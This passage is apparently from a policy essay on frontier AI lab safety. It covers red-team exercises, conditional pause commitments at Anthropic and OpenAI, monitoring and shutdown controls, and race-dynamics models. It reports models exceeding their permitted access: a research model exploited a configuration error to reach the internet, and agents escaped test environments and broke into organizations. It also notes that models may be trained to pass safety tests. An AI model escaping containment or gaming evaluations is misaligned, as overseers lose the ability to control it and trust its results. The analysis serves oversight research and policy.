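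Planted cases take up time that reviewers could spend on real ones. Suppose a reviewer at a lab can read 200 records of AI agents' work a day, and real trouble appears in one of every 10,000, or about once every 50 working days. If the 2005 miss rates applied, a reviewer given two planted cases a day would read 198 real records and catch 70% of the trouble in them, which is equivalent to reading 139 records without missing any. With 20 planted cases a day, the equivalent rises to 151 records. With 100, it falls to 93, because half the records the reviewer reads are fake. A lab would therefore do best with a moderate number of planted cases, although the exact number depends on miss rates, which may be different for AI.

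The experiments used pictures that people could judge in seconds, but a record of an agent's work can take much longer to read. The effect should matter most for staff who check alerts from automated monitors. The monitors aren't subject to it, but the engineers who set their alarm thresholds may raise them after months of false alarms. The red team is less susceptible because it makes attacks rather than waiting for them. Its attacks can also serve as the planted cases that keep the monitoring staff alert.

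Planted incidents work only if staff can't tell them from real ones. Godwin, Menneer, Cave and colleagues (2010) studied searches for two kinds of threat in X-ray images and found that people were worse at finding the rarer kind. A lab that only plants data theft attempts may train its staff to spot data theft but overlook an agent quietly weakening a safety test. Someone has to keep inventing new kinds of incidents, which is a good use of a red team's quiet months.

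### The mock attacks on nuclear plants

In the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran a standing red-team program called the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation. Small teams staged mock attacks on nuclear power plants and tried to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor core. They found serious weaknesses at nearly half of the plants they tested, even though the plants had months of notice.

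In 1998 the commission ended the program, citing its budget. Ending it was certain to save money. The program's benefit was hard to prove, despite the long list of failures it had found, because no terrorists had attacked an American nuclear plant. David Orrik, who ran the exercises, filed a formal dissent. After newspapers reported the decision, the commission's chairman, Shirley Jackson, restored the program before the end of the year. The commission then worked on a replacement in which the plants would have run more of the testing themselves.

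The exercises also had serious flaws, which Congress's General Accounting Office described in *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003). Each plant faced a mock attack only about once every eight years, so a weakness that appeared at a random time would have gone untested for about four years on average. Plants used more guards during the exercise than on an ordinary day. Some attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some carried rubber guns.

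The commission suspended the exercises after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when plants were on high alert, and resumed them in 2003. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires one at each plant at least every three years. That shortens the average time before a new weakness is tested to 18 months. The commission also can no longer drop the program in a tight budget year without breaking the law.

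### How a team can stay in place and achieve little

Finding a weakness doesn't improve safety unless someone fixes it. The General Accounting Office found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors often recorded security lapses in a category that required no formal follow-up. At one plant, an inspector found a guard asleep on duty for more than half an hour. The lapse was put in that category partly because nobody had attacked the plant while the guard slept. AI labs can make the same mistake by treating a broken safeguard as minor because no model exploited it.

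The embedded assessors have little power to prevent this. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but its published terms don't require OpenAI to fix what Transluce finds. METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring when it stress-tested it earlier in 2026, but such a finding protects people only once someone closes the gaps and someone else checks the fix.

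Testers can also grow too close to the people they test. In 2004, the nuclear industry chose Wackenhut, a security company that guarded nearly half of the country's nuclear plants, to supply the mock attackers. These attackers would sometimes face Wackenhut's own guards, and beating them would embarrass their employer. The 2005 law required the commission to deal with such conflicts of interest.

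At AI labs the ties are more often personal. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. The last point seems the most serious. Rotating staff would reduce the personal ties, though the team would lose some familiarity with the systems, but it wouldn't stop a lab from revoking the team's authority. Still, METR's published work doesn't suggest that it has been captured, since it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times.

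Weak tests may be a bigger problem than friendly testers. When Anthropic ran the BBQ bias test, some of its models scored zero, meaning no bias, and staff thought they had made progress. Then a colleague who had helped develop the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they weren't. A lab without that colleague might have reported the score as good news.

Tests for loss of control are harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests. She worries that people talk about "auditing" as if the science were further along than it is. A standing team is still useful, but more for improving the tests than for certifying that models pass them.

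METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an example of that work. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agreed that the risk had been low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

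## What happens to a promise to pause when its condition comes near?

An early warning threshold protects people only if crossing it makes a lab act. In a conditional pause, the lab chooses that action in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling described an extreme version of this in a 1984 lecture, *Self-Command in Practice*. Patients at a cocaine clinic in Denver could write a letter confessing their addiction to someone they dreaded telling, such as a medical licensing board, and leave it with the clinic. They then took drug tests at random times, and the clinic mailed the letter if a test detected cocaine.

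That arrangement has most of the parts a promise to pause needs. Cocaine use is the trigger, the laboratory tests for it, the clinic decides whether to act, and the action is mailing the letter. A pause also needs a condition for resuming, because the AI lab expects to go back to work. The patients could not argue with the laboratory about what the sample meant, and somebody else held the letter. An AI lab, by contrast, usually writes the trigger, runs the test, interprets the result and decides when to resume.

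### Why a lab may not keep a promise it meant

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed how a sincere promise can fail even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. If people believe this, they settle elsewhere. But once a town stands on the plain, the government's best choice is to build the dams. People who foresee this settle there anyway. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is best when the government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out.

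A lab can gain by promising to pause and still have a financial reason to break the promise when its condition is met. Suppose the promise earns the lab trust worth $1 billion from recruits, customers and regulators. There is a 20% chance that the condition will be met, in which case pausing would cost the lab $6 billion in sales and save it $2 billion in accident losses. The expected net cost is 20% of $4 billion, or $800 million, so the promise is worth making. Once the condition is met, though, the lab already has the $1 billion, and pausing would leave it $4 billion worse off. It will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost at least that much. The pause may still be worthwhile for the public, which would bear most of the harm from accidents.

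A lab has more reason to break its promise as its sales grow. If the lost sales double every year, pausing costs $24 billion after two years, and breaking the promise would have to cost $22 billion to deter the lab. Damage to its reputation that would have been enough when the lab was small may no longer be enough.

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom of action, as long as others can see that they have done so. That is hard for a lab that can rewrite its policy whenever its board agrees. It may also be unwise, since a lab that binds itself completely can't correct a badly chosen trigger. A lab might change its mind about pausing because it has new information, or because it now faces losses it always knew were possible. Outsiders often can't tell which reason applies, and people inside the lab may not be sure either.

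### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set safeguards against misuse and theft for each level. If its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until the required safeguards were in place.

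Anthropic defined those safeguards in detail only for the levels it expected to reach soon. It later explained that it had left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about them (Anthropic, 2026). It already thought that some of the protection those levels needed would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and it hoped that governments would be helping by the time it reached them. The promise was therefore vaguest at the levels where a pause was most likely, and a pause there would have had no clear end.

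The 2023 text also allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under a broader exception in a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

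Anthropic made smaller changes as it learned how hard its rules were to follow. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. The company then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It also said its methods couldn't reliably establish the original policy's safety margin, which was meant to ensure a warning before models grew another sixfold in scale.

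The main test of the policy came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards. It had developed classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It applied the safeguards even though it wasn't certain that its model needed them. Anthropic didn't have to pause because the protection was ready, which is how a conditional pause should usually work.

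In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level by excluding more insider threats. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been right that no company could meet the broader standard. But a lab can avoid a pause without breaking its promise if it changes the standard just before having to meet it.

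### What replaced the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strictest safeguards are now in the industry recommendations. Axios reports in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that Anthropic had agreed to pause based on what its models could do and then "dialed back that language."

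Anthropic now has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and it will grade its own progress. Some goals are demanding, such as developing an automated way of attacking its own systems that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program do together. Others are easier to meet, such as launching ambitious security research projects. Anthropic had achieved that goal by April, which shows that the projects had started but not that they had worked.

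Anthropic also has to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how well its safeguards work. The reports have to discuss any gap between Anthropic's own measures and its recommendations for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts have to review them. Under version 3.2 of the policy, from April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review and has to approve the reviewers. The trust is independent of Anthropic's investors and chooses some of the company's directors.

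An appendix to the policy deals with competitors. Time magazine reported when the policy came out that Anthropic still commits to delaying development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic itself judges whether each condition is met. If a rival catches up, the commitment no longer applies, however dangerous the models are.

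Readers asked whether Anthropic could still pause. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it was free to do so "in any circumstances" it considered appropriate. It had always had that freedom, as has every other lab. The 2023 wording was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom not to pause.

The reports have already given outsiders claims to dispute, as METR's reviews show, and it is better for a lab to publish a gap in its safeguards than to hide it. But under the old policy a missing safeguard was supposed to stop work, and now Anthropic has to explain it instead. If METR thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold, Anthropic can publish the disagreement and continue working.

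### Anthropic's reasons, and its critics' reply

Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such trials finish. In doubtful cases, Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

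Anthropic had also expected governments to do more. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic thought federal policy had moved toward competitiveness and growth. The highest level of security also looked unattainable. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

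The other reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. If he is right, a company that pauses alone gives up a great deal and hardly reduces the danger.

The argument on LessWrong was mostly about honesty. Critics said that Anthropic's employees had presented the policy as binding when it helped the company's reputation, and that people had taken jobs or defended Anthropic because of it. They had evidence for the first claim. In October 2023, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued in a LessWrong post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, that policies like Anthropic's were better than a general call for a pause because they specified when to stop and what would allow work to resume.

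Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, answered some of this in his LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't adopt similar commitments. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was committing to pause even if rivals didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's priorities, and that the roadmap and risk reports would do more good.

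The footnote on rivals supports Karnofsky, because anyone who read the 2024 text closely could see that it allowed an exception. It is a weaker defense of what the company's employees said in public, since few people read footnotes and the promise was attractive because it sounded firm. But the critics have to explain what Anthropic should have done in 2026 with a rule it no longer thought it could follow. Keeping the wording and quietly redefining the safeguards would have misled people more than publicly dropping the commitment did.

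Time inconsistency seems to explain at least part of this. Anthropic had foreseen in 2023 that the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company, and it knew then that it would have competitors. By 2026, the sacrifice of pausing alone had become much larger and more immediate, which is the situation the original promise was meant for. Anthropic also learned that its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. That could justify different triggers, but it doesn't by itself justify having so few consequences when a trigger is met.

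In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on a change in the company's beliefs, which nobody outside can observe. Amodei also proposes laws that would limit the speed of development. These would fit his company's argument better than another voluntary promise, because they would also apply to its rivals.

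### OpenAI's two halts

While Anthropic was loosening its commitment, OpenAI still had one in its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards when a model reaches the "Critical" level, so development has to stop only if those safeguards aren't ready. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) instead describes this as a commitment to pause development whenever a model reached that level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

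OpenAI began pausing work before it applied that rule. Right after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one.

OpenAI acted quickly on Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company had run the relevant tests over the previous few days and concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It then stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model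 had reached that level. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed its response by 25 days.

OpenAI's two-week halt, announced on August 18, covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to produce the evidence OpenAI wanted before starting its largest planned run. It wanted to see how the models behaved, whether the safeguards worked and whether there were stronger signs of alignment, but it published no passing scores.

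A second halt began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI announced the halt several days later. It covered training, evaluations and tool use by the company's most capable models. OpenAI said it would have to validate its fixes and do more adversarial testing before restarting, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

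OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on October 1 without internet access, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not continue training the model that had reached the internet. It planned to start a new run with better alignment methods instead, so it gave up some finished work as well as 11 days.

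| Part of the pause | Anthropic's 2023 promise | OpenAI and Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's halt of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model outgrows the available safeguards | A model in development may have reached the Critical level | A model gets unauthorized internet access, with no public promise to halt all such training if this happened |
| Test | Regular capability tests | Internal tests and expert judgment | An alert from the monitoring system |
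| Decision-maker | Anthropic | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal group | OpenAI |
| Action | Pause scaling or delay release | Slow development and stop work in less secure environments | Stop training, evaluations and tool use for the most capable models |
| Condition for resuming | Required safeguards in place | Each workload meets the new security requirements | Fixes validated and more adversarial testing done |

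OpenAI hasn't published the dollar cost of either halt. In August, most of the computing power taken from Astra went to other models, so the main loss was probably the delay to Astra. The September halt was short, but it covered a wider range of models and may have left more chips without useful work. Neither halt took the company's existing products off the market.

OpenAI also delayed a release in September, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The decision, made days before the model could have gone on sale, was probably costly, but outsiders couldn't check it because they didn't know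 what standard the model had to meet.

### Do pauses after an incident show that promises work?

OpenAI's response to Astra is the best evidence so far that an advance promise can affect how a frontier lab acts. The company had written the rule before it had the model. When its tests gave a worrying result, it interpreted the result cautiously and acted overnight, although it could have argued that the framework applied only to models that had definitely reached the threshold.

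But the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks before. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, although it said the incident had made them more urgent. In its announcement, it gave both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have responded the same way to the test result without the break-in.

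The September halt is even weaker evidence about advance promises. OpenAI halted after something had gone wrong, and it had strong reasons to do so whatever it had written earlier. It faced a Senate investigation and newspaper reports about its agents' behavior on government websites. If the company in the earlier example were in that position, continuing might cost it more than the $4 billion it would lose by pausing. An incident can temporarily solve the problem of time inconsistency by making the danger visible and making it expensive to refuse to stop.

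A pause that depends on an incident comes too late to prevent that incident. This is tolerable if the first accidents are small and resemble the worse ones that might follow, and OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot." But such a pause doesn't protect against a danger that first appears as a catastrophe. Incidents also lose their effect. By August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was reporting that every major lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents, and most of those incidents hadn't led to a pause.

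Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not pause. It told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. TechSpot noted in September that Anthropic's agents had also escaped a test environment and broken into three organizations. Two companies are too few to show that they acted differently because OpenAI still had a rule and Anthropic had removed its own. OpenAI's models had also caused a larger incident and possibly reached a higher level of cyberattack skill, which could explain the difference.

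The halts show that a large lab can stop some of its most important work and restart it within weeks, which weakens the argument that any pause would be ruinous or would never end. The next pause may also be easier, because OpenAI has had practice and has said it expects to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. But an 11-day halt is little evidence of whether the company would accept a six-month one.

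### What makes a trigger usable

A lab that promises to pause at a threshold has to be able to detect that threshold with the tests it has. Since those tests are often inconclusive, it also has to decide what probability of having crossed the threshold is enough to pause. Suppose pausing would cost $500 million, and continuing past a real threshold without safeguards would cause $5 billion of expected harm. The lab should pause as soon as it thinks there is a 10% chance that it has crossed the threshold. If it waits until it is 90% sure, it is behaving as though the pause would cost $4.5 billion.

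This favors OpenAI's standard of "cannot rule out" over a demand for proof, but the standard gets less useful as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. If every new model meets a trigger for pausing, the lab will either pause all the time or start ignoring the trigger. Anthropic responded by writing a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. That works for reports because they take little effort, but a lab needs better tests to decide on an expensive action such as a long pause.

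The trigger also has to come early. A model might cross it just after a round of tests, so the warning has to cover the interval until the next round, plus the time needed to interpret the results and build the safeguards. With tests every six months, a month for interpretation and three months to build the safeguards, the lab needs ten months of warning. Testing every three months reduces that to seven. The sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy would last more than 15 months if the scale of training grew fourfold a year, but only about nine if it grew tenfold.

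The wording of a condition can matter as much as its timing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that would compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. If progress depends on the square root of researchers' productivity, because computing power is also scarce, doubling productivity speeds up progress by only 41%. Researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the rate of progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic said that it had meant the rate of progress, which is harder to double under that assumption. It was better to settle this in April than after a model had met one definition but not the other.

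Someone then needs the authority and the means to act. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was serious enough for OpenAI's 30-minute rule to apply, the run continued for about two hours too long.

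OpenAI has since made stopping much faster. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the controls it applies to a model from training to public release. According to a summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a central system called Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if researchers forgot to build a stop function into their programs, and frontier models are also cut off if Control Room itself fails. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work is supposed to stop automatically.

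Whether a promised pause happens depends partly on how many people must agree to it. Suppose three people each have an 80% chance of recognizing a real emergency, and they judge independently. The work has a 99% chance of stopping if any one of them can stop it, but only a 51% chance if all three must agree. If each person also has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the work stops unnecessarily 27% of the time under the first rule and 0.1% under the second. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if a halt lasts only an hour. A mistaken restart exposes people to the danger again, so it makes sense to let one person stop the work but require several to agree before it resumes.

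OpenAI's November document also makes delay the default when nobody can agree. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says that it will stop training or withhold the release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days before training resumed in October, went further and proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. These rules require somebody to show that work can continue, whereas a conditional pause requires somebody to prove that it should stop, so under these rules an ambiguous test delays the model.

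The people who decide what counts as enough evidence still work for the company that wants to continue. OpenAI says it is still building toward full safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, so it restarted in October without a finished standard to meet. It also told METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, that it had fixed all the weaknesses they had found that affected its production safeguards. Neither group had verified the fixes when Reuters reported this in October.

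## How does competition wear safety commitments down?

A lab's rivals may carry on whether or not it stops. Two labs can both want to keep a costly precaution and still both drop it, because each pays the full cost of its own precaution while the other gets half the benefit.

### Two labs and one precaution

Suppose two labs each spend $2 billion a year on a precaution against an accident that would cost each of them $100 billion, whichever lab caused it. The yearly chance of the accident is 1% if both labs keep the precaution, 2.5% if only one does, and 4% if neither does. If only one lab drops the precaution, it releases models sooner and takes $1 billion a year in sales from its rival. The table gives each lab's expected yearly loss.

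| | Lab B keeps the precaution | Lab B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps the precaution | A: $3.0 billion; B: $3.0 billion | A: $5.5 billion; B: $1.5 billion |
| Lab A drops it | A: $1.5 billion; B: $5.5 billion | A: $4.0 billion; B: $4.0 billion |

Both labs would rather keep the precaution together than drop it together. But each lab saves $1.5 billion by dropping it, whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the whole industry.

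Not knowing when the danger will come makes the problem worse. Suppose the labs knew that all the danger from a ten-year period would fall in one particular year. A lab that kept its precaution that year would lower the chance of an accident by about 15 percentage points. That is worth $15 billion to the lab itself, against $3 billion in running costs and lost sales, so both labs would keep the precaution without any agreement. If the danger could come in any of the ten years, the precaution is worth only $1.5 billion a year to the lab and still costs it $3 billion, so neither lab keeps it in any year.

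Uncertainty also lets the labs disagree about whether they have a problem. If A believes the danger is a quarter as large, it expects to lose $2.25 billion a year when both labs keep the precaution and $1 billion when neither does, so it would turn down a joint promise even if it trusted B completely.

Labs make this choice repeatedly, which helps sustain precautions because a rival can retaliate. If B would notice within a year that A had dropped its precaution, and would then permanently drop its own, A would gain $1.5 billion in the first year and lose $1 billion in every later one. A would lose money overall if the rivalry lasted three years or more. If B took three years to notice, the rivalry would have to last about eight years for A to lose overall. A lab that expects somebody to win the race by 2028 therefore has little reason to fear retaliation.

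### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

The example has only two labs, and neither can win outright. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was. The model also includes enmity, or how much each team minds losing. At full enmity, a rival's safe AI is as bad to a team as a disaster.

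The table shows the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when skill ranges from 0 to 2.

| Whose skill the teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams generally raises the risk, because each team becomes less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. But it can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. If skill ranges from 0 to 4 and enmity is one half, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners.

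Knowing rivals' skill adds danger because a team can then work out exactly how much care it has to give up. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader cuts its care to the size of its lead divided by the enmity, since the runner-up could otherwise overtake it. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.1 ahead ends up with a 90% chance of disaster, while a leader that is a full point ahead can be completely safe. Teams in the model can't see each other's precautions, so this result is not a reason to hide precautions. In the two-lab example, retaliation works only if each lab can see what the other has dropped.

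Experiments with a simplified race support part of this picture. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind made more unsafe choices, and their rivals' behavior and the first round also mattered. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis and had not preregistered them as predictions. Unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, so the experiment tests the urge to catch up but leaves out shared harm.

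### Why rivals move when a single owner would wait

In the earlier examples of real options, nobody else could take the opportunity while its owner waited. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies two rivals who can each deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, its system is safe and it takes the whole prize V. Otherwise there is a disaster, and each rival loses D.

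Going first is therefore worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and going second is worth −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so a rival prefers to go first once πV exceeds I, however large D is. A single owner of both projects would wait until πV exceeded I + 2(1 − π)D.

Suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe, deploying costs $40 billion, and a disaster would cost each rival $1 trillion. The rivals would deploy once the prize reached $50 billion, whereas a single owner would wait for $550 billion. Even the winner expects to lose money on prizes up to $300 billion, a range Tan calls the "suicide region." If the disaster were twice as costly, the single owner would wait for $1.05 trillion, but the rivals would still deploy at $50 billion. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a worse war gives a country more reason to wait, because it can hope to avoid the war altogether by holding its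 fire.

The result depends on comparing only two choices, going first and going second. With a prize of $200 billion, going first is worth −$80 billion and going second is worth −$200 billion, but if neither rival deployed, both would get zero. A rival that trusted the other to wait would also wait. Tan assumes the race has already begun and each side takes the other's advance for granted. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who look at the choice before a race starts and find that cooperation can last if the expected harm is greater than the advantage of going first. The disagreement is largely about what each side believes the other will do, which better evidence about the size of the danger wouldn't settle.

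Tan also assumes that the winner takes everything. If the loser kept a quarter of the prize, the rivals' threshold would double to $100 billion, and if the winner and loser split it equally, neither would gain by going first. Several labs sell competing models today, so the assumption is a guess about future systems.

### How much speed competition adds

The rivals in Tan's model choose only when to deploy. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines how fast labs develop AI. He uses the same scenario as in his work on compute, an 18-month transition with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each of three labs decides how much of its compute to spend on capability research. It considers the danger to its own business but not to the other two, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance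 of winning.

In this model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes about 6% of the scenario's total hazard. The fear of losing the prize accounts for roughly nine tenths of that requirement. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept the same delay for a 0.2% reduction.

| Situation in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
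|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row represents a near halt, and it looks so good partly because the model leaves out what customers would lose by waiting. The results in every row also depend on safety research making progress in the meantime. Without that progress, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would gain by slowing down.

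The figures for different numbers of labs assume that an extra lab adds no danger if everyone keeps the same pace. If each new lab adds danger of its own, the labs may race less hard as more join, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

He also inferred, rather than measured, how strongly the prize drives the labs. He assumed racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then calculated how much an early arrival must matter to make them do so. On average, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, it accounts for 44%, and most of the gap comes from labs ignoring the harm they do to each other.

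Competition can also cancel part of an improvement in safety. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk in Gan's scenario would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by speeding up, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

Openness has the opposite effect in Gan's model from its effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, because Gan's labs share their research as well as news of their progress. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Publishing delays or secret projects would bring back some of the race. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use the findings.

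### What the companies' records show

Labs have written exceptions for competition into their safety policies. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception.

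The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause is sound for some kinds of misuse, because a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents little harm if a criminal can already get help from a rival's. The reasoning is much weaker for models that act against their makers' intentions, because one lab's uncontrolled system doesn't make another's any less dangerous. The clause covers both cases. It also ties the minimum level of safeguards to the least careful developer. If every lab had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above the worst lab's and still meet the clause's last condition.

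The broadest comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four got a lower grade this time and only Meta got a higher one.

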